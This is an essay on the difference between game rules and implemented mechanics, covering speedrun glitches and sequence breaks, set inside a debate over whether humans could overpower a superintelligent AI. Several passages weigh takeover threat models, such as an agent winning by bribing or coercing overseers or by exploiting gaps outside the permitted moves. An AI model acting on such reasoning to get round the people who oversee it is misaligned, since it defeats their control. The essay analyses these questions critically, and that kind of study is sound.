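# Game rules, implemented mechanics, and whether the physical world has a rulebook

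## The argument about games and the world

Speedrunning means finishing a video game as fast as possible. Many of the fastest routes depend on behaviour the game's designers never planned. Characters pass through walls, doors open without their keys, and in extreme cases the player makes the running game carry out new instructions. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat these routes as evidence in a dispute about how much power a very intelligent system could gain over people, while the other side takes its evidence mostly from chess.

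### The handicap and the reply

Chess players of unequal strength often even out their games with "odds", meaning that the stronger player starts with a piece missing. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used odds to test a claim about AI. Robert Miles had compared humanity's fight against a superior AI to an amateur's game against a grandmaster, which the amateur cannot expect to win whatever the details. titotal, an amateur with an Elo rating (the number chess uses to predict results) of about 1100, played Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. Those ratings give the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost one game in ten.

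The method was to trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual piece values, the amateur starts ahead by 39 points to 30. Once all the bishops and knights have been traded, the lead is 27 to 18, which is much larger in proportion. Smaller handicaps helped less. With Stockfish two bishops down, titotal won about half the games. With Stockfish a rook down, titotal needed about twenty games to get a draw and about thirty more to win.

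titotal's conclusion was fairly modest: some gaps in resources are too wide for any amount of intelligence to close, so people who caught a hostile AI early might beat it. Others infer more. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* does the sum for AlphaZero, a chess program rated at about 3500. If a pawn is worth 200 rating points, a missing queen should cut the program to about 1500, and a grandmaster at 2500 should crush it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* moves from chess to the strategy game StarCraft, where a 30-second head start would probably let great human players win consistently, and from there to an imagined game called "Conquer the World", which no lone agent could reliably win however clever it was. The view under attack is the one that gives *We'd Lose*, a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,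 its title.

The chess evidence has changed since titotal played. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it sets few traps for one who won't. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the top programs could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Then contributors to Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, trained versions of it for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a person now needs nearly the strength of an international master, a rating of around 2400, to break even in blitz against Leela when it gives up its queen. The AlphaZero calculation had put the figure at 1500. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up a queen in return for a knight and played more than 400 games against masters and grandmasters, at three minutes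 a side plus a second a move. One of them, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

Slower games favour the human. Without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in blitz against elite grandmasters and 2321 in Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes each. Still, titotal's figures seem to reflect how poorly suited Stockfish is to odds games as well as how much a queen is worth. This weakens the experiment more than the inference. Leela made all its gains within the rules of chess, and a program with only a king and three pawns would still lose to a careful beginner.

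The reply to the inference therefore rests on the claim that the world, unlike chess, has no fixed set of moves, rather than on better chess programs. titotal grants that the world has secrets, new technology, betrayal and far more strategies, all of which favour the more intelligent side, but adds that the gap in resources could also be far wider than a queen. Clancy, responding to the AlphaZero calculation, suggests that chess may leave too little room for radically new ideas, so superior intelligence would count for more where more strategies were available. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same difference. Chess is deterministic and hides nothing, so a program can look many moves ahead, while people in the world often have to decide with limited information. Both could be right, since an agent might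 have more options in the world than on a board but know less about where each of them leads.

Set out in full, the reply has four steps:

1. The rules of a game and the workings of a game are different things, and the workings often allow what the rules or the designers meant to exclude.
2. Skilled players find that difference and win through it.
3. The physical world has workings but no written rules.
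4. So a capable agent in the physical world can use everything the workings allow, and limits found in games with fixed rules do not carry over to it.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about games that anyone with a console can check. Step 3 is nearly trivial as a claim about physics, but it doesn't cover the laws, contracts and locks that people have added to the world. Step 4 contains two conclusions, one much stronger than the other. The weaker conclusion, that a limit measured on a chessboard does not transfer to the world, does not imply the stronger one, that an agent in the world can use everything physics allows.

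In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Bailey recommends speedrun glitches as a way to build intuition for what strong optimisation looks like. One of his examples is a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64*. Karnofsky explains in *Tool-assisted speedrunning* that the maker of such a run assembles it frame by frame in a slowed-down emulator (a program that imitates the console). Bailey's lesson is that software can be free of bugs in normal use and still be insecure against someone who steers it into the narrow conditions where it fails. A reader objected that such glitches rest on knowledge from outside the game, since a speedrunner can study the game's code but nobody inside the physical world has its code to study. Another reader answered that learning programs find glitches from inside a game, with no model of how it works. That is a fair answer, since it shows that an agent can do without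 the code, but it leaves open how many failed attempts the agent can tolerate.

### Rules, mechanics and glitches

Game scholars disagree about what "rule" and "mechanic" mean. In *What is a Game Mechanic?*, Lo, Thue and Carstensdottir (2021) reviewed 329 publications and found 49 definitions of "game mechanic", some of which equate mechanics with rules and others with actions. In *Defining Game Mechanics*, Sicart defines mechanics as the methods that agents invoke to interact with the game world. Aarseth and Grabarczyk, whom Lo and colleagues quote, treat rules as the mechanics that the player perceives. In *Rules in Computer Games Compared to Rules in Traditional Games*, DeLeon (2013) explores a suggestion that rules differ in nature between the two kinds of game. The four-step argument needs a distinction that most of these definitions do not make, between limits that people uphold and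 limits that hold by themselves.

A *rule* is a limit that someone states and others uphold. The "No foreign coins" notice on the machine is a rule. A traveller can break it, and nothing happens unless somebody acts.

A *mechanic* is a limit or an effect that follows from how a system works, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the machine releases a bottle when a disc of a certain size and weight drops past its sensor. A traveller can use this mechanic or fail to use it, but nobody can break it.

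The *intended design* is what the makers meant the system to do and to prevent. Here, they meant the machine to give a bottle for the full price and no bottle for less. The *implementation* is what actually runs, in this case the slot, the sensor and the motor behind the glass. A *glitch* is behaviour that the implementation produces but the intended design excludes. If a cheap foreign coin matches the size and weight of the right one, the machine gives the traveller a bottle for it. The traveller has broken a rule and used a mechanic in a single act, and the machine has worked exactly as built.

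### Three sets of options

The question "What can the agent do?" has at least three answers, and the argument about games and the world goes wrong when it switches from one answer to another.

The *permitted* options are those the rules allow. The *available* options are those this agent can carry out with its current position, tools, access and knowledge. The *physically possible* options are those that no law of physics forbids. Everything available is physically possible, but most of what is physically possible is out of any given agent's reach. Being permitted does not make an option available or physically possible, and being forbidden does not rule out either. For example, the rules allow a traveller with no money to buy a bottle, but the traveller can't pay for it. The rules forbid using a matching foreign coin, but a traveller who has one can still use it. Opening the machine from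 behind with a drill is physically possible, but it is not available to someone without a drill.

The handicap inference uses how far a player gets with permitted moves as a bound on what an intelligent agent could do at all. This is harmless in chess between programs, because a program can submit only legal moves. In other settings, the possible actions include more than the permitted ones, so the bound needs a separate defence.

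The four-step reply has a similar weakness between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is about what physics forbids, so it can show at most that the set of possible options is enormous. Step 4 is about the options available to an agent. It does not follow from step 3, because the absence of a rulebook does not show that a particular agent, with its knowledge and means, could find a possible option and carry it out before somebody stopped it.

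### How a console runs a program

The difference between design and implementation is easiest to see in video games, because the whole implementation sits in one box. A console is a small computer with a screen and a controller. Its processor carries out instructions one at a time, and its memory holds numbers. About 60 times a second, a typical game reads which buttons the player is pressing, works out what follows, and draws a new picture on the screen. If a player holds "right" for half a second, the game reads that button press about 30 times.

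The game stores whatever it tracks from one picture to the next in memory as *bytes*. A byte is a row of eight switches, each on or off, so it has 256 possible settings, which programmers number from 0 to 255. One byte might hold the number of lives the player has left, another the character's distance from the left edge of the screen, and another the number of the current room. A wall consists only of bytes that describe it and instructions that compare the character's position with those bytes. If the instructions skip the comparison in some odd case, the character goes through the wall.

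The Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, had 2,048 bytes of working memory. That memory can be in 256 to the power of 2,048 different states, a number with more than 4,900 digits. A game's designers have only a minute fraction of those states in mind. Play will never lead to most of the others, but it can lead to some of them.

The instructions are also bytes. The processor keeps track of its place in the program with an *address*, the number of a place in memory. It fetches the byte at that address, carries out the instruction the byte stands for, moves the address on to the next instruction and starts again. Some instructions replace the address with a different one, which is how a program repeats a step or takes one of two paths.

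Nothing in a byte marks it as a number or an instruction. On the Nintendo console, the byte 232 means "add one to the number in register X" (a register is a slot inside the processor) if the processor fetches it as an instruction. Elsewhere in memory, the same value may be a character's distance from the edge of the screen. The only difference is whether the address the processor uses to fetch its next instruction ever points to it. In ordinary play, that address never points to the stored distance, because the programmers designed the game to keep it among the instructions, but the hardware doesn't check that it stays there. If a fault sends the address into the region where the game stores positions and scores, the processor will execute them as instructions.

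### A chess match in a room

Now suppose the odds game takes place in a room. Two players sit at a table with a wooden set and a clock. The stronger player has given up a queen, and the weaker player is good enough to win with the extra queen if only moves on the board matter. An arbiter watches, enforces the laws of chess, and gives the winner a prize.

In a chess match, it is a rule that a bishop moves only diagonally. A player can still push it straight ahead, and it will stay there until someone objects. The clock has a mechanic: one side runs down until a player presses the button. The intended design is a contest decided by chess skill. The implementation is the particular table, clock and arbiter, who can see only what is in front of him. The match has a glitch if the button is so worn that a light press fails to register, because one player's time then runs down during the other's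 turn.

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky uses "logical" chess to mean a version in which the rules of chess are the laws of physics and nothing exists but the board and two minds. Every possible move in logical chess is therefore permitted. In real-world chess, by contrast, a player might bribe the opponent. The games against Stockfish and Leela were close to logical chess, so they provide a lot of evidence about it but little about the physical setting in which chess is played.

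How much the stronger player gains from being able to act outside the board depends on what that player wants. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* points out that flipping the board over would probably count as a forfeit, unless the player could also overpower or coerce the opponent or the judges. An illegal move can't win a game of chess, because the rules define what a win is, but a player who wants the prize needs the arbiter's decision, which can be influenced by means other than moves on the board. Arbital's *Real-world domain* gives a similar example in which the aim is transport. A robotic driver that ran a hedge fund and hired a human to drive the car would no longer be limited to steering and braking, and would be acting in a domain where "anything goes so long as it works".

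The weaker player is in the room too, and can call for help, lock the door or refuse to go on. This makes the room different from the console as well as from logical chess. The full-text version of *Embedded Agency* opens with Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a set of controls and stays out of the game's reach. But an agent in the world is, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, "just another physical system, made of parts that can be modified", and other people can modify them. An open room therefore does not by itself give the stronger player an advantage. The reply to the handicap inference also needs the claim that the stronger player will find more of what the room allows than everyone else in it, and soon enough to matter.

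## How to tell a rule from a mechanic in a game

Whether a limit in a game is a rule or a mechanic depends on what happens when a player tries to cross it. If the attempt fails, or the system responds automatically, the limit is a mechanic. If the player can cross it and any consequence depends on somebody objecting, it is a rule. If the game's maker then changes the program so that nobody can cross the limit, the rule becomes a mechanic.

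DeLeon describes two races that give different results on this test. In one, an organiser tapes a maze on the floor and puts a prize in the far corner. The runner must reach it within 45 seconds without stepping over the tape, but can step over it, take the prize and leave while the organiser protests. In the other, a traveller runs through an airport to catch a plane. No one has to enforce the airport's walls, and a late traveller misses the plane whether or not anyone thinks that fair. The airport also has rules, such as the ban on jumping the gates. A traveller who jumps them may still board in time, but the police may be waiting when the plane lands.

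In Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros.* (1985), the player steers a plumber called Mario from left to right through levels full of pits and enemies. The table applies the test to ten limits on how the game is played.

| Limit | What happens when a player tries to cross it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mario falls when nothing is under him | He falls, whichever buttons the player presses | Mechanic |
| The screen doesn't scroll back to the left | Mario stops at the left edge | Mechanic |
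| Mario can't walk through walls | He stops, except in a few odd positions where he gets inside | Mechanic, but not quite the one the designers intended |
| Walking into an enemy hurts Mario | He shrinks or loses a life | Mechanic |
| Each level has a time limit | Mario loses a life when the timer reaches zero | Mechanic |
| The second player can't move Mario during the first player's turn | The second controller has no effect on him | Mechanic |
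| The second player mustn't stand in front of the screen | The first player can't see, and complains | Rule |
| Two friends agree not to use the pipes that skip levels | The pipes work as usual, but the friend won't count the game | Rule |
| Nobody may change the game's memory with a cheat device | The device works, but a leaderboard's moderators reject the run | Rule |
| A leaderboard bans controllers that press buttons automatically | The controller works, but the moderators reject the run if they find out | Rule |

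The time limit is the easiest of these to mistake for a rule, because losing a life looks like a penalty for breaking one. But in the tape race somebody has to time the run with a stopwatch, and may not know whether it took 44.8 seconds or 46.2, whereas Mario's program keeps the time and takes the life automatically. Some sports video games also have fouls, and the program applies the penalty. A foul in such a game is another move with a consequence, while on a real court a referee has to see the foul and call it.

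A player who gets Mario inside a wall hasn't broken a mechanic, because the mechanic was never "nobody passes through walls".

Most of what people call cheating in a video game falls under the last four rows. DeLeon lists five conditions that players usually accept without discussing them:

- They use only the standard controls, so no tools that alter memory and no save states (stored copies of the machine's memory from which play can restart).
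- They leave the hardware alone.
- They make their own moves, without a substitute or a bot.
- They don't disturb their opponents outside the game.
- They play the game as its maker released it, with saved progress that comes from actual play.

People disagree about where these conditions stop. One Super Nintendo controller could play back a recorded sequence of moves at the press of a button. Players of the shooting game *Quake* set up single keys to do much the same thing, and DeLeon, who was one of them, recalls that it seemed less questionable because more people did it. Players' opinions can change a rule in this way, but they don't change the strength of gravity in *Super Mario Bros.*

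Turning a rule into a mechanic changes what players need to know. If friends agree not to use a certain weapon, everyone has to remember the agreement. If they switch the weapon off in a settings menu, as players of *Super Smash Bros.* can do with its items, a newcomer can't break the ban even by accident. *Just a Cyberplace* (Mosca, 2011) gives two examples from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. The official computer version carries out the effects of the cards automatically, so the text on the cards describes mechanics. An unofficial version, *Magic Workstation*, leaves the players to apply the effects, so the text is a set of rules that they can get wrong or cheat on.

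### Reaching the goal and winning

It may seem odd that anyone respects a limit that they could simply cross. The philosopher Bernard Suits built the explanation into his definition of playing a game, in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Hemmingsen (2023), in *What is a Metagame?*, quotes the definition with a label on each part ("lusory" comes from the Latin for play):

- The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs that the player tries to bring about. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
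- The *lusory means* are the ways of getting there that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The *constitutive rules* prohibit efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- The *lusory attitude* is the player's acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible.

A person who has never heard of golf can check whether a ball is in a hole, but would need the rules to check whether somebody has won. Someone can therefore achieve a game's prelusory goal without winning. A runner who walks across the tape and takes the prize hasn't won the race, and a chess player who gets the prize by bribing the arbiter hasn't won the game.

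An agent that wants to win a game has a reason to follow its constitutive rules, because winning means achieving the prelusory goal within those rules. If the agent wants only the prelusory goal, its only reason to follow them is what other people will do if it breaks them.

Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, argues that speedrunners still follow rules as well as pursue a goal. If the prelusory goal is to get to the ending as fast as possible, the efficient method is to alter the program so that the ending loads at once. Speedrunners instead press buttons on a controller, which is far less efficient, and their community excludes people who secretly do anything else. So a speedrun in which every glitch is acceptable still fits Suits's definition.

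This affects the second step of the four-step argument, which says that skilled players win by finding and using differences between a game's rules and how it works. Speedrunners' wins count only because other speedrunners have agreed to accept them. A runner who takes Mario through a wall goes against the intended design but follows every rule of the competition. Speedruns show that people can reach a goal by routes the designers excluded, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when others haven't agreed to accept the result.

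### Whether video games have rules at all

The first six rows of the table suggest a stronger claim, that video games contain no rules. Boluk and LeMieux (2017), in *Metagaming*, defend it with an example from baseball. Major League Baseball's official rulebook doesn't define gravity or friction, because the players get those from the world. The makers of a video game have to program them, and the code takes the place of a rulebook. Boluk and LeMieux count only agreements between players as rules, and conclude that "There is no cheating in Super Mario Bros." Somebody who edits the program has changed the equipment, like a batter who hollows out a bat and fills it with cork.

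Mosca had reached a similar position six years earlier with a different argument. For Mosca, a *prescriptive* rule, such as a country's law, is an instruction that only makes sense if the person it applies to is free to disobey. A *descriptive* rule, such as a pizza recipe or a law of physics, describes how to get a result. Mosca argues that a computer doesn't follow rules, because it can't disobey its program, and that a player moving Mario deals with objects on a screen much as people deal with furniture at home. Liebe (2008), in *There is no Magic Circle*, had already pointed out that computer games contain their own rules, so players don't have to uphold them. DeLeon takes up Liebe's example of solitaire. With physical cards, the player must understand and respect the rules, but on a computer the forbidden moves aren't available.

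These writers draw different conclusions from the same premise. If Suits is right that playing a game means accepting rules, a program without rules lacks something a game needs. Mosca answers that not every game has rules and that whether a program is a game depends on how the person using it treats it. Boluk and LeMieux answer that the software is only equipment people use to make games. They call these games *metagames*, and playing *Super Mario Bros.* for speed is one example.

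Browne raises an objection involving *Overwatch*, a team shooting game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2016, in *Boluk and LeMieux's Metagaming*, a review of the book. Players discovered that they could crash the server by jumping at certain spots as either of two characters, Genji or Hanzo. According to Motherboard's *Overwatch players are crashing servers to avoid losses in new competitive mode*, the match then vanished without affecting anyone's record of wins and losses, so a team about to lose could avoid the defeat. Blizzard couldn't fix the fault immediately. It threatened to ban anyone who exploited it and, Browne reports, carried out the threat. One player quoted in Player.One's *'Overwatch' Players Using Genji Server Crash Exploit Will Get Banned* said he had permanently lost his account after using the trick a couple of times.

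If a video game has only mechanics, the crash was as much a part of *Overwatch* as shooting is, and nobody cheated. Browne thinks this shows that the distinction fails in practice, even if it is sound in theory. The crash was cheating in relation to the other players, whatever it was in relation to the program. Browne's second example is looking at an opponent's screen. The program doesn't prevent this, but competition organisers go to great trouble to stop it.

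The objection defeats part of what Boluk and LeMieux say. They contrast video games with traditional games, but Browne is right that competitive *Overwatch* depends on voluntary limits just as a card tournament does. "There is no cheating" is true of one person alone with a cartridge, but false as a general statement about playing video games. The distinction between rules and mechanics still holds, and it describes the case better than either side's slogan. The crash was a mechanic, while the ban was a rule that Blizzard stated and upheld. Boluk and LeMieux could accept all of this, since they place the rules in the metagame, and Browne concludes that players can cheat at a metagame.

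Blizzard made similar threats in at least two other cases. In one, players used the character Mei's ice wall to reach places where she could attack without taking damage. PC Gamer's *Overwatch director warns of "aggressive" action against Ice Wall exploiters* (2017) reports that the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, promised punishment before a fix had arrived. In the other, a bug let players bring other characters into a football mode meant only for Lúcio. Gameranx reports that Blizzard had already tried to remove it, and that Kaplan said the company was discussing action against people "deliberately using the bug". In each case, the company relied on a rule until it could change the mechanic.

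A rule can also use the word "deliberately" to treat a player who stumbles on a bug differently from one who plans around it, even though the program did the same thing for both.

### What counts as a glitchless run

Speedrunners compete in categories with different rules. An *any%* run only has to get from the beginning to the credits, "through any means necessary", as MediaCommons' *The Life and Death of Ocarina of Time Speedrunning* puts it. A *100%* run typically also has to collect all optional items and upgrades. A *glitchless* run can't use glitches, or at least not the ones its community has banned.

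Even any% runs don't allow literally "any means." Hemmingsen sorts the usual prohibitions into four groups: modifying the hardware, altering the program, deceiving viewers (for example by splicing several attempts into one recording), and using cheat codes. A cheat code is a secret input that the programmers put into the game, perhaps to choose a level or make the character invulnerable. The ban on these codes is puzzling because they are already in the program and the player can often enter them with the ordinary controller. In *Sonic the Hedgehog*, runners may not use the code that selects a level, but they may use glitches that carry them from near the start of some levels to the end, even though both let them avoid playing parts of the game.

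Hemmingsen's explanation is that speedrunners care above all about subverting what the programmers planned, and the programmers planned the cheat codes. This seems right, at least for the cases Hemmingsen discusses. Oddly, it means that speedrunners need to know the programmers' intentions to apply their own rules, even though those intentions don't bind them.

The same need causes more trouble in glitchless runs. Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* examines the adventure game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*. The game's runners settled their glitchless rules by voting on a list of techniques, and they openly say they find "glitch" hard to define. Some of the difficult cases involve no fault in the program. A runner can have the hero, Link, jump off a ledge holding a bomb so that the explosion throws him further, or let him die on purpose so that he revives nearer the next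 objective. The designers meant explosions to push Link and meant him to revive, but they presumably didn't mean players to use either as a way to get around.

Ricksand recounts that Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* divides speedruns into two kinds. "Finesse" runs take the play of an ideal player to an extreme, and "deconstructive" runs use glitches to break the game's scripted order. Ricksand objects that a run with a deliberate death is neither, since an ideal player wouldn't die on purpose and no glitch is involved. He prefers a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape, in which a glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an *exploit* is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. He wants a principle that allows exploits in a glitchless run but excludes glitches and cheat codes.

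Ricksand finds no satisfactory test in the philosophy of sport for which techniques a speedrun may use. If the program is the rulebook, everything it can do is legal, including cheat codes. If the rules are whatever the players agree on, the same run could set a record one year and be invalid the next. If the rules follow from the best interpretation of what the game is for, deliberate deaths are banned, because the game presents death as something to avoid. Ricksand instead proposes allowing a technique exactly when its use doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. The bomb jump is then acceptable because explosions push people in Link's world, but in most games an invincibility code is not, because nothing in the story makes the hero invincible. He admits that this gives no guidance for abstract games, and he is unsure whether it allows a mid-air sword stroke that lengthens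 Link's jump. His proposal would also disqualify most of the runs on current lists.

Ricksand's principle might well produce a more orderly category, but a rule doesn't need a principle behind it to be a rule. As far as Hemmingsen knows, no category excludes all or even most glitches. In practice, "glitchless" means leaving out particular glitches to keep challenges that runners enjoy. When one trick cut the any% record for *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* from around 53 minutes to 12, the new times stood, and runners opened a separate category without the trick. That looks like a convention, and it is arbitrary in the same way as the height of a basketball hoop. The console runs the banned and permitted techniques in the same way.

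### Reading intentions off the code

If a glitch is behaviour that the intended design excludes, then nobody can identify one from the program's behaviour alone. Some argue that since the program lets Mario into a wall, the designers must have permitted it. Others wrongly assume that the program does what the designers intended. Hemmingsen quotes the critic Seb Franklin, who wrote of speedrunners passing through walls "coded to be impassable", and Scully-Blaker's correction that a wall players can pass through is coded to be passable.

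In one dungeon of *Ocarina of Time*, many walls look solid, but the player has to walk through them to make progress. Elsewhere in the game, speedrunners pass through closed doors that an ordinary player would take to be barriers. The program is following its instructions in both cases, so deciding which of the two the designers wanted takes other evidence, such as how the dungeon's route depends on the false walls, the manual, or the designers' later statements. Ricksand thinks it is legitimate to infer from the game as a whole what a hypothetical designer would have intended. That inference draws on the story, the challenges and the rewards, and the fact that a move works adds very little to it.

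A fix is better evidence of what the designers intended. When Blizzard prepared one for Mei's ice wall, the company made clear that it had never wanted her in those places. Players had been using the trick for several weeks by then, and someone studying only the program could have confirmed that it worked but not whether anyone had intended it.

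## Sequence breaks and movement the designers did not plan

The designers of adventure games usually want players to do things in a certain order, but they often leave that order out of the program. Instead, they put the next item on a ledge meant to be too high to reach without an ability from an earlier item. The program checks only where the character is, not what the player has done before. When somebody gets onto the ledge early, players call it a *sequence break*.

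### The early Space Jump in Metroid Prime

In *Metroid Prime*, a 2002 GameCube game by Retro Studios, the player explores the planet Tallon IV as Samus, a bounty hunter in an armoured suit. Her Space Jump Boots let her jump a second time in mid-air. They are one room away from the Landing Site, which Metroid Wiki identifies as the first room she visits on the planet. The designers meant players to get them much later. According to Gameranx, the player first has to find the Boost Ball, which lets Samus roll up steep ramps, and then travel almost all the way back to use a half-pipe beside the landing site. Retro Dodo calls going for the boots any sooner in the remastered version "a pointless exercise".

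In the original North American version, a player can have them within minutes of landing. The fan site Metroid 2002's *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking* gives the inputs:

1. Samus stands at the back right edge of her ship, and the player switches to the Scan Visor, which reads information from objects.
2. The player holds the L button to lock her view on to a glowing plant above a distant door. The plant is too far away to scan but close enough to lock on to.
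3. The player taps B and flicks the stick to the right, which makes Samus dash sideways.
4. The player lets go of L a split second later. Samus keeps flying to the right and lands on the ledge.

Samus can reach the ledge by dashing with an early release of L, and two jumps over pits then take her to the boots. The designers meant to keep players without the Boost Ball off that ledge, but the program only checks whether anything solid is in Samus's way and whether she has touched the boots.

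The boots then let Samus reach other places early. She can jump to a pack of five missiles, which also gives her the ability to fire them. She therefore never has to fight the Hive Mecha, the boss that guards the usual launcher. A missile opens the door to a shrine containing another upgrade, the Morph Ball. That door has an explicit check, but it only tests for a missile, not for how Samus got one. Inside, she can jump across a pit where the designers had planned a fight with beetles. The fight doesn't start if she stays high enough.

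The term "sequence breaking" seems to come from Metroid Prime, though players had been taking shortcuts through games long before then. On 18 January 2003, Steven Banks posted on the GameFAQs message board that he had collected the Gravity Suit and the Ice Beam without first beating Thardus, a rock monster that the designers had put in the way. The thread's early title named only the items and the monster, but by 11 February it was "Metroid Prime Sequence Breaking".

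Later versions of *Metroid Prime* closed some of the routes. Most of these versions lack the dash from a scan target, but players found replacements. SDA Knowledge Base's *Metroid Prime/Early Items* explains how to lock on to a Seedling, a creature in the next room, and keep the lock while walking backwards to the ship, even after the door between Samus and the creature closes. Samus can then dash as before. Metroid 2002's *Speed Tricks* adds a faster but much harder method that starts from a beetle. The change removed one way of reaching the ledge, but the program still did not check whether the player had the Boost Ball.

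Players had been collecting the Plasma Beam, a weapon, before the Grapple Beam, and Retro made a different kind of change to stop them. It put a lock on the door in the Player's Choice version, a North American re-release. SDA Knowledge Base reports that players of that version can't get the Plasma Beam first. Wikitroid's *Sequence Breaking* describes a similar change in the *Metroid Prime Trilogy* collection, where an invisible wall blocks a tunnel until Samus has the Spider Ball. Both changes made the intended order part of the game's mechanics.

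Some shortcuts that players call sequence breaks were probably part of the design. Wikitroid notes that it is nearly impossible to get stuck in *Super Metroid* by entering an area without the expected equipment, which suggests that its designers foresaw such visits. In *Metroid Fusion*, players who get through one section early find a secret conversation. Shortcuts that the designers intended aren't glitches, even if they depart from the usual order.

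The changes to *Metroid Prime* are also less clear evidence of intention than they look. In *Interview with LeRoy Strauss*, on the fan site Samus.co.uk, the interviewer addressed Strauss as a member of the game's team and asked whether Retro or Nintendo had wanted the changes. Strauss didn't know for sure but thought it was a bit of both. He said he was flattered that people had played the game in such depth.

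### The Minus World

Level 1-2 of *Super Mario Bros.* (the second level of World 1) runs underground and ends at a pipe back to the surface. Behind a wall to the right of that pipe is a hidden room, the *warp zone*, where three more pipes lead to Worlds 4, 3 and 2. The designers meant players to reach it by breaking through the ceiling, running along the top and dropping in at the far end. This route scrolls the whole room onto the screen before the player enters a pipe. The scrolling triggers the message "WELCOME TO WARP ZONE!" and sets where the pipes lead.

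Mario can get in another way because the program checks only a few points on his body against the blocks around him. If one of those points is inside a block, the program pushes him out. TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, calls this wall ejection. The program normally pushes him against the direction of his movement, so he ends up on the side he came from.

Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World* describes a common way to reverse the push. The method requires the larger Mario. The player breaks most of the ceiling bricks near the exit pipe, leaving one beside the pipe's upright part. Mario then faces left and jumps backwards into the lower left corner of that brick. If he is positioned correctly, the program pushes him right, through the wall and into the warp zone. He can then enter a pipe before the screen has scrolled far enough for the program to set that pipe's destination.

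The pipe works anyway, because the program already has a number to use. In doppelganger (2024), in *the minus world explained v2.0*, the explanation starts from a table of destinations:

| Row | Left pipe | Middle pipe | Right pipe | Where the designers meant it to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | End of level 1-2 |
| 1 | 36 | 5 | 36 | End of level 4-2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Hidden area of level 4-2 |

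The program uses each number twice, as the world to load and as the picture to draw above the pipe. Pictures 0 to 9 are the digits, and picture 36 is blank. The room at the end of level 4-2 has only a middle pipe, so the designers filled the other two places with blanks. With no pipes in those places, players could not load world 36 from that room.

One byte selects the row. If it is zero, pipes work normally. The program sets the byte to 4, 5 or 6 when the screen scrolls to the end of a warp zone, and keeps only the last two binary digits when Mario enters a pipe. In binary, 4 is 100, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110, so the results are 00, 01 and 10, or rows 0, 1 and 2. But a hidden object near the end of level 1-2 has already added one to the byte, making it 1. Its last two digits are 01, which selects row 1, the row for level 4-2. Level 1-2 has all three pipes, so Mario can enter the left one and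 go to World 36.

The hidden object lets the screen keep scrolling past the exit pipe, and doppelganger thinks it should take effect only when Mario is at the top of the screen. The test for this is faulty and passes about half the time, wherever he is. TheTVDB's entry for the video series episode *New Discovery for Minus World in Super Mario Bros!* (2022) lists a fix that changes one instruction so that it compares two numbers instead of combining them bit by bit. If the byte had stayed at zero, the pipe would have taken Mario back to the surface.

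World 36 has no level data of its own. The program looks up the world number and gets 51, then reads the byte 51 places into a table that is only 36 bytes long, so the byte comes from another table. Its value is 1, the number of the underwater area in levels 2-2 and 7-2, so Mario arrives in a copy of level 7-2, which the designers had drawn for a different place in the game.

The copy has no way out, because its exit pipe takes Mario back to the start until his time runs out. In the original levels, hidden markers set where the exit pipe leads, and each marker works only in the world whose number it carries. A marker has three binary digits for that number, enough for eight worlds, so none can match World 36 and the pipe's destination stays unchanged.

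The screen shows "World -1" because the program draws a blank, the usual dash and a 1, which players read as minus one. *Super Mario Bros' Glitch World* (Boudreau, 2016) reports that the missing number above the pipe does not send Mario there. The popular theory blaming that number seemed right because, according to doppelganger's account, the number and the correct destination both depend on the screen scrolling to the end.

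Nintendo has dealt with the trick in several ways. It removed some of the bricks in the arcade version, but Super Mario Wiki reports that players can still get through in other places. In *Super Mario All-Stars*, the pipe leads to World 4. *Nintendo World Championships: NES Edition* runs the original game with an added check for the wall trick. If the check detects the trick, it moves the player back to an earlier point while the clock keeps running.

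### Repeated floors in Super Mario 64

*Super Mario 64* (1996) stores each of Mario's three coordinates as a *floating-point number*, a format that can represent very large distances by keeping a limited number of digits and a scale. To find the floor below him, the game first converts the coordinates to 16-bit integers, which have 65,536 possible values, from −32,768 to 32,767. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* explains that a coordinate outside that range wraps around to a value inside it.

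In Ukikipedia's example, a coordinate of 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. If Mario is at 66,536, far beyond the edge of the level, the program subtracts 65,536 and checks for a floor at 1,000. If the level has a floor there, Mario can stand at 66,536, although the screen shows nothing under him. The same happens at 132,072 and every 65,536 units after that. Players call these invisible copies of the level's floors and ceilings *parallel universes*.

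The designers meant to keep Mario inside the level, so the program doesn't move him to a place with no floor. This is enough in normal play, because the space between the level and its nearest copy is empty and he can't walk across it. The pannenkoek2012 Wikia says the programmers didn't expect him to get far enough from the centre for the numbers to wrap. But he can cross the gap if he moves fast enough, because the program moves him in four steps per frame (one update of the picture) and checks for a floor only at the end of each step. At a speed of about 262,144 units per frame, each step is about 65,536 units long and ends over a copy.

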